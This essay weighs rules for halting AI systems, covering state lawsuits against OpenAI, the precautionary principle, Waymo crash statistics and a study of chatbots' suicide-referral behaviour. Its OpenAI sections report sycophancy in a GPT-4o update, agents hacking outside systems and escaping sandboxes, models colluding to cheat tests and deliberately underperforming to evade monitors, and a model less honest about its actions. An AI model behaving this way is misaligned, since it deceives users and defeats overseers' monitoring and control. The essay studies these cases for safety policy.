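Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, alleging that it broke state consumer protection laws and created a public nuisance. Their attorneys general say OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and to imitate compassion, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached some users to harm themselves or others (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*). *States Sue OpenAI, Saying its Popular Chatbot is Hurting Children* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the alleged coaching extended to suicide and killing. OpenAI answered that ChatGPT has protections for different ages that many other AI products lack.

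The states want court orders changing how ChatGPT works, deletion of data, civil penalties and damages. They also want to stop OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can meet certain conditions. As Stanciuc describes them, these demands would not switch ChatGPT off. Courts also issue orders in this kind of lawsuit only after judgment, unless the state asks for one sooner, as Florida did.

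The eight lawsuits are a weaker warning than eight independent ones would be, because the attorneys general acted together, on the same day and with similar allegations. If several of the lawsuits rely on the same deaths and the same tests of ChatGPT, a regulator should count that evidence once.

### The precautionary principle

The idea behind this view is known in environmental policy as the precautionary principle. Philosophers and lawyers have argued over it for decades, and it has a weak and a strong form.

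The best-known weak form is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. It states that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. For a chatbot, this means the operator can't refuse a halt merely because the cause of a death is still unproven, but may refuse for other reasons, for example because the halt would do too much harm.

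The strong form of this view requires action. In 1998, a group of scientists and activists who met at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, declared that people should take precautions against threats to health or the environment even before cause and effect are fully established. They also declared that whoever proposes an activity should bear the burden of proof. If these principles were applied strictly, a credible suspicion would oblige a company to halt its chatbot until it had shown that the chatbot was safe.

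Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, considers the weak form sensible and close to a truism, but he attacks the strong form in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) and *Laws of Fear* (2005). Precautions carry risks too, so a principle that forbids every action with a possible risk to health also forbids the precautions. If a government bans nuclear power, utilities may burn more coal, which also kills people. If it keeps a new drug off the market until the drug is proven safe, some patients die for lack of it. Sunstein concludes that the strong form rules out regulation, inaction and everything in between, and that it seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others.

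His objection fits the case of Replika. *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples et al., 2024) reports a survey of 1,006 students who used the app. Thirty of them volunteered that it had stopped them from attempting suicide. These are self-reports from people who chose to use Replika, so they can't establish that it saved anyone. But someone who would halt a chatbot because of a few disturbing transcripts can hardly dismiss the students' accounts as unproven. The strong principle would forbid Luka to keep Replika running because of the transcripts, but it would also forbid anyone to switch it off because of the students' accounts.

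Daniel Steel, a philosopher of science, replies in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) that Sunstein has left out proportionality. In Steel's account, a usable version of the principle has to specify how serious the harm must be, how good the evidence for it must be, and what precaution to take. Proportionality adds two requirements, consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the version used to justify a precaution must not also forbid it. Efficiency means choosing the least costly of the consistent precautions.

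Suppose a regulator's rule is to act whenever there are credible reports that something contributes to deaths, and it is considering switching off a general-purpose chatbot for everyone. If there are equally credible reports that the chatbot keeps some people alive, the rule forbids both the halt and continued use, so the halt fails the consistency test. The regulator can demand better evidence or more serious harm, and see whether the case for the halt still meets the higher standard when the case against it doesn't. Or it can look for a narrower precaution, such as suspending the companion mode for minors for 60 days and referring users in distress to a crisis service. The rule permits this if nobody has credible evidence that it would contribute to deaths. To meet the efficiency requirement, the regulator must then check whether a less burdensome measure, such as limiting the length of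 conversations, would protect minors equally well.

This answers Sunstein's charge that the strong form must forbid everything, because a precaution can pass the test whenever the evidence against it is weaker than the evidence for it. It also explains why Califano's suspension of phenformin was defensible. Patients could switch to other treatments, and he had no evidence that switching would cause a comparable number of deaths.

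Steel's reply helps less when the evidence is equally poor on both sides, which may be the usual situation with chatbots. A company can nearly always find users who credit its product with saving their lives, and a lawyer can find transcripts that look damning. If a regulator keeps raising its standard of evidence until only one side meets it, the result may depend on who has collected more testimony. A regulator who can't separate the two sides this way needs to know how many people die with the system running and how many would die without it.

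## The view that death rates should decide

On this view, an operator should halt a system if people die at a higher rate with it than they would with whatever it replaces, and otherwise leave it running. Nobody has to show that the system caused any particular death.

Suppose human drivers in a city kill 100 people a year, and automated cars covering the same miles would kill 20. The 20 victims would be identifiable and some of the crashes would be on video, but nobody could name the people the change had saved, because nothing happened to them. If a regulator halted the cars after one shocking crash and human drivers took over again, about 80 more people would die each year.

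Single cases can also mislead in the other direction. Suppose instead that the automated cars killed 150 people a year, always in crashes where a speeding driver or a careless pedestrian was partly to blame. Investigators could examine all 150, find another cause in each, and never notice the 50 excess deaths.

Comparing death rates avoids the question that makes suicides so hard to attribute, which is what one person would have done without the system. It also gives deaths caused by a halt the same weight as deaths caused by continued use. But it requires a count of deaths, a measure of exposure, and a rate for the alternative. Driving is the best test of the view because exposure has an obvious unit, the mile. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, puts the American rate in 2013 at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

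### Reporting crashes without judging their cause

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), collects reports of crashes involving automation. Under its older rules, manufacturers had to report a death only if a third party alleged a defect, according to NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (Roach, 2026). Their reports were quarterly and did not identify which cars had automation.

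In 2021 NHTSA added a reporting order based on timing. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), requires a company to report a sufficiently serious crash if the automation was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began through the end of the crash. The company doesn't have to decide whether the automation contributed.

The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving at least in some conditions, and "Level 2" systems, which steer and control speed while a human driver stays fully engaged. Its main terms are these:

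| | Automated driving systems | Level 2 systems |
|---|---|---|
| Report within five days of learning of the crash | A death, a person taken to hospital, a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user struck, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle towed away | The same, except for tow-aways |
| Report by the 15th of the following month | Other crashes with property damage likely to exceed $1,000, or with less damage if the automated car was the only vehicle or struck something | None |

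The order took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs for three years from its issue on 24 April 2025. A company that fails to report can face a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, and up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

A fixed 30-second window is quick to apply and hard to evade. If a system hands control back to the driver two seconds before impact, the crash still counts. A crash also counts if the driver tried to switch the system on during those 30 seconds and it did not engage. The company can't wait until it has verified the facts, because a news report or a lawsuit is enough to start the deadline.

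The drawback is that the list mixes very different crashes. It includes a death caused when a speeding driver hits a driverless car waiting at a red light, but may omit one caused when a driver whose attention has lapsed after an hour of automated driving crashes a minute after switching it off. Borderline cases also still require some causal judgement, since a car that touched nothing counts as involved if someone alleges that it contributed to the crash, for example by braking suddenly.

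The order therefore produces a list of linked deaths and other crashes, which isn't enough to calculate a rate. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* says that companies need not disclose how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel. It also notes that a manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed data may report more crashes than one that relies on customer complaints. Comparing raw counts would then penalise the manufacturer with better data.

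The 2025 amendment relaxed the order's one-day deadline for reporting the most serious crashes, but Roach says that NHTSA often did not begin its own follow-up for several days. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticises another change, the end of reports on Level 2 crashes whose only serious result was a towed car. This change does not affect the count of deaths, but deaths are so rare that regulators also need to learn from less serious crashes.

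### How many miles without a death?

Suppose a fleet drives n miles and nobody dies. Its true death rate could still be above zero, because a somewhat dangerous fleet can be lucky. If the true rate is λ deaths per mile and deaths occur independently, the chance of seeing none is e^(−λn). The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

> e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

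After 100 million miles without a death, the rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 deaths per 100 million miles, almost three times the human rate. Bringing that upper bound down to the human rate would take about 275 million miles without a death (3 / 275 million ≈ 1.09 per 100 million).

Kalra and Paddock reach the same figure by treating each mile as a separate trial. If R is the chance of getting through one mile without a death, the chance of getting through n miles is Rⁿ, and the number of miles needed for confidence C is ln(1 − C) / ln(R). With C at 95 per cent and R at 99.9999989 per cent, this gives 275 million miles. They calculate that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

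The figure of 275 million miles is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. After one death the upper bound is about 4.7 / n, so the fleet would need 435 million miles. A system that killed people at a fifth of the human rate would have a 45 per cent chance of failing the shorter test because of at least one death.

Estimating the death rate takes far more driving than showing that it is below a given limit. Kalra and Paddock find that estimating a rate similar to the human one to within 20 per cent would take about 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that mileage estimates in the billions, from RAND and others, rely on a normal approximation that is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. It proposes a test based on the upper confidence limit for fleets with between zero and ten fatal crashes. The objection does not apply to the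 figure of 275 million miles, since neither derivation above uses that approximation.

To decide whether to halt a fleet, a regulator must calculate how many deaths would show that it is worse than human drivers. A fleet as safe as human drivers would average 1.09 deaths in 100 million miles. By chance, it would have three or more about 10 per cent of the time, and four or more about 2.5 per cent of the time. A regulator who wanted 95 per cent confidence would therefore have to wait for the fourth death. But a fleet twice as deadly as human drivers has only an 18 per cent chance of reaching four deaths in that distance, so this rule would leave most such fleets on the road.

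Supporters of this view can accept weaker evidence. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes uses 50 per cent confidence for vehicle components, and 64 million death-free miles would be enough at that level. Supporters can also count injuries, which are about 70 times as common as deaths. A few million miles can then provide useful evidence, if fleets that injure fewer people also kill fewer.

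### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

The largest such comparison comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human at the wheel. Waymo compares its crashes with those of human-driven passenger vehicles on surface streets in the same areas, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most.

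| Outcome | Crashes expected at the human rate | Waymo's crashes | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The crash counts are calculated from the reductions Waymo publishes, and the intervals from those counts as if the human rate were exact, which it isn't. Waymo raises the human rate for reported injuries to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes thought to go unreported to the police. Without this correction, the reduction would still be large, at about 74 per cent.

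Waymo gives no separate result for deaths because its cars have driven too few miles for the result to be statistically significant. Their total mileage is close to RAND's figure of 275 million miles, but that figure applies only to a fleet with no deaths and to the average American road. Waymo's comparison excludes freeways, where its cars have driven little, so it can't show how they would perform at freeway speeds.

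Waymo's researchers developed the method and the company publishes the results, but outsiders can check much of the work using NHTSA's crash reports and Waymo's data files. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed version of the analysis covering 56.7 million miles, found no type of crash in which Waymo did significantly worse than the human benchmarks. NetChoice, a technology industry group, reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes and 68 per cent fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police. Insurers fund the institute and have reason to want accurate figures, but Waymo presents it as a research partner.

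*Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that some safety advocates call Waymo's data incomplete. For example, Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, even if the car allegedly contributed, because police data on human drivers leave them out too. This makes the comparison fairer, but if a Waymo car caused other people to crash by stopping in odd places, the data would miss those crashes.

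The comparison also depends on which human drivers are included. Waymo's benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, and Kalra and Paddock report that drunkenness was a factor in 41 per cent of fatal crashes. Removing those crashes but keeping the miles unchanged would lower the national rate from 1.09 to roughly 0.64 deaths per 100 million miles, and a fleet would need about 466 million death-free miles to show that its rate was as low. Waymo argues that the whole driving population is the right benchmark for measuring its effect on the status quo. This is reasonable if its passengers would otherwise have driven themselves or been driven by a typical driver. If they would have taken a professional taxi, the right comparison is with taxi drivers, but Waymo says no public data are good enough for that comparison.

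Newer cars are also safer than old ones, whoever drives them. A study by the reinsurer Swiss Re, done with Waymo, therefore compared Waymo's cars with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90 per cent fewer injury claims than those newer cars and 92 per cent fewer than human-driven cars of all ages, so vehicle age explains little of the difference.

Even Waymo says it decides whether its cars are safe enough before releasing each version, based on whether the design and test results meet set criteria, not on its crash record. It says it uses the road data afterwards to validate that process. US regulators have not set an acceptable rate. Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026) describes a three-year, $5 million project to gather data for the country's first performance standards for automated vehicles.

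### Averages and fixable defects

A system can reduce deaths overall while increasing them in one group. Suppose a chatbot prevents 60 suicides a year among adults and causes 20 among teenagers. On balance 40 fewer people die each year, but the adults benefit from a system that causes teenagers' deaths, and neither the teenagers nor their parents agreed to this.

A defender can reply that the operator should compare rates for each group and halt the system only for those where it does worse. In this example, the operator would switch the chatbot off for teenagers, saving all 60 adults and the 20 teenagers. Waymo's results give some reassurance about particular groups, with 93 per cent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 86 per cent fewer involving cyclists.

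But smaller groups have fewer deaths, so their rates take longer to establish. The same problem arises with individual types of crash. Waymo's data include 9 head-on collisions that set off an airbag, against an expected 13, a difference that could easily be due to chance. We therefore can't infer from the overall reduction of 82 per cent that Waymo's cars reduce head-on collisions, which are often severe.

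A low average death rate also doesn't justify leaving a known fault in place. In July 2026 NHTSA wrote to developers of driverless cars that it had found "a clear pattern" of the cars interfering with police and other emergency workers. According to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026), some had driven into active emergency scenes or blocked ambulances. A patient who dies because an ambulance arrived late won't appear in crash statistics, so a fleet's death rate can look excellent while leaving out such deaths. Regulators have also acted on single events without waiting for a death rate, as California did when it suspended the driverless taxi company Cruise in 2023.

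Someone who wants death rates to decide can accept this objection by comparing the faulty fleet with the same fleet after a repair, as well as with human drivers. Suppose a fleet prevents one death a month on balance, and a fault in it kills two people a year. If the company can repair the fault while the cars keep running, a halt would lead to more deaths without any benefit. If it has to take the cars off the road for a month, one more person dies, and the repair makes up for that within six months. A year-long halt would lead to 12 more deaths, which the repair would take six years to offset. On this reasoning, the company should always repair a fixable fault, but should halt the fleet only if the repair requires it and is quick enough.

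Systems also change while researchers are still collecting data on them. Waymo pools its results across all its software and hardware versions because dividing them would leave too few miles for each version. The pooled figure is good evidence about the company's record but weaker evidence about a recent update, which could be what a regulator has to decide whether to halt.

### Rates for chatbots

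Chatbot use has no standard unit comparable to miles driven. Suppose chatbot A has ten million users who talk to it for five minutes a day, and 100 of them die by suicide in a year. Chatbot B has one million users who talk to it for two hours a day, and 20 of them die by suicide in the same year. B's death rate is twice A's per user, but A's is 12 times B's per hour of conversation.

Counting by person is better than counting by hour of use. A car can hit someone only while it is being driven, but a person's risk of suicide continues after the conversation ends. Counting by hour would also let a company improve its record by keeping users talking longer, which critics consider one of the dangers of chatbots.

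Agreeing on a comparison group is harder. Without the chatbot, a user might have talked to a friend, called a crisis line, searched the web, opened another chatbot or done nothing. The group would also have to be as distressed as the users, because people in distress often end up using a chatbot, as Techdirt points out.

The rarity of deaths is less of an obstacle for chatbots than for cars, because the most popular chatbots have so many users. At the invented baseline used earlier, 10 suicides per 100,000 people a year, a study would have to follow about 240,000 users and as many non-users for one year to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubled risk. To have the same chance of detecting a 10 per cent increase, it would need more than 16 million people in each group. The largest chatbots have that many users, but a modest difference between the kinds of people in the two groups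 could by itself produce a 10 per cent difference in suicide rates.

Comparing two versions of the same chatbot would avoid much of this difficulty. A company could remove companion mode for a randomly chosen half of its users and see whether fewer of them die than in the other half. Because the two halves would contain similar people, the trial could show whether companion mode does more harm than good, which bears directly on whether to halt that feature. It could not show whether the chatbot as a whole does more harm than good, because everyone in the trial would still be using it. Somebody would also have to match accounts to death records, which raises serious privacy questions, and the company would have to agree to the trial or a regulator would have to require it.

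## The view that dangerous behaviour should decide, before anyone dies

A fourth view is that the operator should halt a system once it behaves dangerously in tests or ordinary use, even if no one has died. A rule based on death rates, by contrast, can't halt a system until enough of its users have died for a difference in the rates to show.

Suppose testers pose as suicidal teenagers, and a chatbot encourages suicide in 30 of 1,000 conversations. Anyone can read those 30 replies, and there is no need to work out what the teenagers would have done without the chatbot, because they weren't real. The testers can repeat the conversations to check that the result wasn't a fluke, and repeat them again after engineers change the model to see whether the change worked. The rule therefore comes with an obvious condition for restarting the system.

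Tests are also quick. A company can run a thousand scripted conversations in a day, whereas detecting a doubled suicide risk would take a year and nearly half a million people. Engineers who find that a car's brakes fail on the test track keep it off the market without waiting for a crash.

The weakest point of this view is that, while the danger of failed brakes is well understood, it is much less clear which chatbot replies make a death more likely.

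OpenAI has acted on a system's behaviour several times without attributing a death to the system. Each time it gathered most of the evidence and made the decision itself, so much of what outsiders know comes from the company's own account.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

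Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off. But the automated tests of the model's behaviour looked good, and a small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. It relied on the automated tests and the user trial, and released the update.

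The user trial was a poor check on this fault because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings from users. Those ratings can favour agreement, and the update's training had rewarded replies that earned them.

The release finished on Friday 25 April. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports of ChatGPT supporting delusions and destructive ideas. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI acted fast, and the episode lasted about five days from the start of the release. But OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week, so a great many people could have encountered the fault in that time.

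OpenAI set no condition for bringing the update back. It promised instead to block future launches over behaviour problems, even when measures such as user trials look good.

Users lost little in the rollback because a working older version was ready. That version flattered people less, but the rollback did not establish that it was safe. OpenAI kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT until February 2026.

The episode supports halting a system because of its behaviour, but not using test scores alone to make that decision, since the scores were fine even though the testers were right to be uneasy. We know they were right only in hindsight. If OpenAI blocked every update that made some tester uneasy, it would probably block harmless ones too.

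### Two pauses in training

A pause in training is milder than a halt because it takes nothing away from users. OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 are still useful examples because the company described what it stopped and what it required before restarting.

The first followed the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI also had early evidence that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, might reach "Critical", a level of hacking ability at which its safety policy calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, until it had secured its research systems and gathered more evidence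 from smaller runs that the models behaved as intended. It restarted that run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

OpenAI also adopted a rule for later alarms (Forlini, 2026). If automated monitoring detects that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. This makes sense for a training run because a needless pause only delays an experiment. An operator that applied the same rule to a whole chatbot would keep cutting off millions of people over false alarms. It would be more sensible to apply the rule to a single conversation.

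A rule like this also requires someone to monitor how AI systems behave. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff failed to notice for weeks that a group of models was colluding to cheat on tests. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring, which it estimates uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

After the incident, OpenAI built a test from it. The company gave models the hardest tasks from the original evaluation in a simulated environment and recorded whether they tried to break into the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model run without its usual safeguards, did so in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra never did. The main practical advantage of acting on dangerous behaviour is that engineers can reproduce the behaviour and correct it, as they could here after a single incident.

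The second pause began in September, after a research model got limited access to the internet. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the model queried a public chatbot during a search task, through a gap in the company's restrictions. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models until it was confident it had additional safeguards, and it expected to have to pause again, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026).

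OpenAI ended that pause and resumed training on 1 October, as it disclosed on 23 October (The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)). The pause lasted 11 days by the company's own count, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the internet, and the company fixed these before resuming training.

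This is better evidence than an assurance, but OpenAI chose the test, ran it and decided that the fixes were good enough. Outsiders learned of the restart three weeks later. On 22 October two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, reported several other weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

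### GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model was more persistent than earlier ones in completing tasks, but the company had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. PYMNTS, citing the Wall Street Journal, adds that the model did worse than its predecessor on tests of whether it followed people's wishes, and that it was less honest with users about what it had done.

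Here OpenAI withheld a more capable model from the public because of its own tests, whereas it had earlier released a GPT-4o update that some testers doubted. But it published no score that the model would have to reach before release. Beaumont describes a delay, while PYMNTS describes a cancellation, with OpenAI concentrating on making future models safer, so it is not clear that anything would lead OpenAI to release this one.

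### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Anthropic once pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped the pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, and under the new version it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

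In mid-August Anthropic said that its most capable models would not require a pause if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). About two weeks later it disclosed that it had paused some training for several weeks, after incidents that included unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5 (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026).

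So a company can drop a pledge to pause and still pause. But a pledge lets outsiders predict when the company will stop, and complain if it doesn't. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that how long such efforts last would depend partly on market pressure.

Anthropic's argument about competitors is weaker for chatbots, because a company that withdraws one version can usually offer its users the previous one instead of losing them to a rival.

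### What chatbots do after a user declines help

Most of OpenAI's pauses concerned hacking or loss of control. To apply the same approach to suicide, a regulator would need a test that gives comparable results across chatbots. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) provides such a test.

They tested 17 chatbots from eight companies in September 2026, with 150 conversations each. Every conversation followed a script:

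1. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, at one of three levels of severity.
2. When the chatbot recommended outside help, such as a crisis line, a doctor or a friend, the user declined. If the next reply still recommended help, the user declined again, up to ten times.
3. The user changed the subject and sent ten lines about medieval history, whatever the chatbot replied.

Language models judged the replies. A member of the research team independently judged 100 of them and agreed with the models on 91 per cent of judgements.

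The 17 chatbots recommended outside help in their first reply in 99.7 per cent of conversations, so a test of first replies alone would have missed how they differed later. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help through an average of 9.94 refusals by the user, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 through an average of 0.01. Eight of the chatbots stopped after a single refusal in at least half of their conversations. Chatbots that stopped sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support.

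Nepal and colleagues did not grade any reply as right or wrong, because nobody knows how persistent a chatbot should be. A halting rule has to choose anyway, and the choice matters enormously. Here are three possible rules, applied to their results:

| Withdraw a chatbot if | Chatbots withdrawn | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| In more than half of conversations, it stops recommending outside help by the tenth refusal | 12 of 17 | All four Claude models, GPT-6 Sol, ChatGPT's default model |
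| In more than half of conversations, it never recommends outside help again after the change of subject | 7 of 17 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, ChatGPT's default model, Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| In more than half of its replies to refusals, it doesn't ask about the user's safety | 3 of 17 | Gemini 3.7 Flash, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.7 |

The three chatbots that break the last rule were the most persistent in repeating the referral, but they rarely asked whether the user was safe. Claude Opus 5.5 almost never repeated the referral after a refusal, but it asked about safety in every reply to a refusal, and it mentioned outside help again after the change of subject in 76 per cent of conversations. Only GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna pass all three rules, and OpenAI has released newer versions of both that break the first.

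### Sampling error in one threshold

Take the second rule, about what happens after the change of subject. GPT-6 Luna failed to return to outside help in 68 of its 150 conversations, or 45.3 per cent, so it stays below the limit of half. The standard error of a failure rate p measured in n conversations is

> √(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.453 × 0.547 / 150) ≈ 0.041

The 95 per cent interval, about two standard errors either way, runs from 37 to 53 per cent, so GPT-6 Luna's true rate could be above the limit. ChatGPT's default model failed in 66 per cent of conversations, with an interval from 58 to 74 per cent, so it is over the limit by more than chance would explain.

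A chatbot with a true failure rate of 45 per cent would exceed the limit by chance in about one test in ten. With 600 conversations per test, that would happen less than one time in a hundred. Extra conversations are easy to run, so a regulator could run a larger test whenever a result is close.

Repeating the same script more times wouldn't remove all the uncertainty. The 150 conversations used only 15 opening messages, ten times each. If a chatbot tended to respond the same way to a given opener, the results would contain less information than 150 independent conversations would. In the extreme case, they would be only as informative as 15 conversations, and the margin of error for GPT-6 Luna would grow from 8 percentage points to about 25. OpenAI also told Fortune (2026) that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version of the model and how testers run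 it.

Comparing a new version with the old one avoids having to agree on an absolute limit. GPT-5.6 Luna returned to the subject of outside help in 89 per cent of conversations and GPT-6 Luna in 55 per cent, a fall far larger than sampling error. A regulator could order OpenAI to restore the older version, as the company has done before with GPT-4o. But the same update can look like progress on one measure and decline on another. In all five pairs of versions that Nepal and colleagues compared, the newer one stopped recommending help sooner, yet Claude Opus 5.5 returned to the subject more often than its predecessor, in 76 per cent of conversations against 59.

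A limit of half would be far too high for the worst behaviour, such as encouraging suicide, which a regulator might allow in no more than one conversation in 1,000. By the same arithmetic as for miles without a death, 150 conversations without the behaviour show only that its rate is probably below 2 per cent. The regulator would need about 3,000 to show that the rate is probably below one in 1,000. Testing that many would take a day or two, which is far more practical than driving 275 million miles.

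### What tests can miss

The script used by Nepal and colleagues rarely exceeds 22 user messages, whereas Adam Raine talked to ChatGPT for months. A model could pass a short test but fail after weeks of conversation, when it is responding to a long history with the user. OpenAI had a similar problem with a model built for long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use exposed new kinds of failure that the company's pre-release tests had missed. The company paused access and built new tests from those failures.

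Defenders of the view can therefore reply that operators should monitor real conversations as well as run tests, and keep adding what they find to the tests. This is a good reply, but it gives up some of the view's promise, because some users may already have been harmed by the time their conversations reveal a fault. Monitoring also achieves nothing if nobody acts on the alarms, and Raine's parents allege that nobody acted when his messages were flagged.

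A model may also behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. Nepal and colleagues tested the chatbots through the interface for software developers, without the extra instructions and safety filters that a consumer app may add, so app users could get better or worse replies. More worryingly, a model might recognise a test and behave well only then. OpenAI found that Astra, when instructed to evade its monitors, could deliberately do badly in evaluations without being detected. Testers can reduce both problems by using the app and making their conversations look ordinary, and they can check the results against a sample of real conversations.

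Companies might also train a model to pass the test. Nepal and colleagues published their whole script, so a developer could teach its chatbot to mention a crisis line whenever a suicidal user starts talking about castles. The chatbot would pass the second rule even if this helped no one. An outside body could guard against this by keeping its scripts secret and changing them often. OpenAI did something similar when testing Astra's hacking ability. It suspected that the model had already seen the problems in a public test, so it built another test from recently disclosed security flaws. Training to the test would also matter less if the behaviour it measured were known to protect people, because the training would then protect them too.

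The most serious objection remains that a bad reply does not necessarily lead to a death. No study has established that a chatbot that accepts a user's refusal to call a crisis line leads to more suicides than one that repeats the number ten times. Repetition might persuade some people to call and make others close the app. A regulator that withdrew 12 of the 17 chatbots for stopping too soon might save lives, change nothing or push people towards something worse.

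Defenders can answer that some behaviours don't leave this doubt. If a chatbot encourages a suicidal person to die, nobody benefits from that reply, and it could plausibly do harm. The operator doesn't need to know how many deaths the behaviour causes before withdrawing the version, as long as users can go back to an older one that doesn't do it. It is less clear how long a chatbot should keep recommending outside help, because too little and too much could both plausibly do harm. A company could settle that with a randomised trial that measured whether users sought help, which would be much faster than counting deaths. Until somebody runs one, a poor score for persistence in recommending help is a good reason to investigate a chatbot, but only a weak reason to halt it.

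## Can a single death be attributed to an AI system?

Scripted tests can show that a chatbot replies badly, but not whether a bad reply has ever led to a death. An investigator can instead start with a death and ask what part the chatbot played. The answer depends heavily on what the investigator means by "caused". Courts and coroners use at least three meanings, and people use a fourth in public debate.

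### Four tests of cause

Under the strictest test, a death is attributed to an AI system only if the system was the sole cause. Almost no death meets this test. When a driverless car hits a pedestrian at night, for example, the darkness and the pedestrian's decision to cross there are also causes. A halting rule based on sole cause would therefore almost never halt a system. Courts don't apply this test to other products, but people apply it without realizing when they list a dead person's other troubles and conclude that the chatbot can't have been to blame.

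Under the but-for test, an AI system is a cause of a death if the person would have lived without the system. A death can have several but-for causes, so a history of depression doesn't rule out a chatbot as another. But the test fails when either of two causes would have been enough alone. Suppose a man dies after following dangerous advice about his tablets that he got from both a chatbot and a web forum, and either source would have persuaded him. Removing only one of them would not have saved him, so by this test neither caused his death.

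The phrase "without the system" is also ambiguous. A court hearing a claim about a defective chatbot compares it with a properly designed one, while an operator considering a halt has to compare it with whatever users would turn to instead. If a well-designed chatbot would have sent the man to a doctor, the defect caused his death, but a halt would still not have saved him if he would have moved to a rival chatbot with the same defect.

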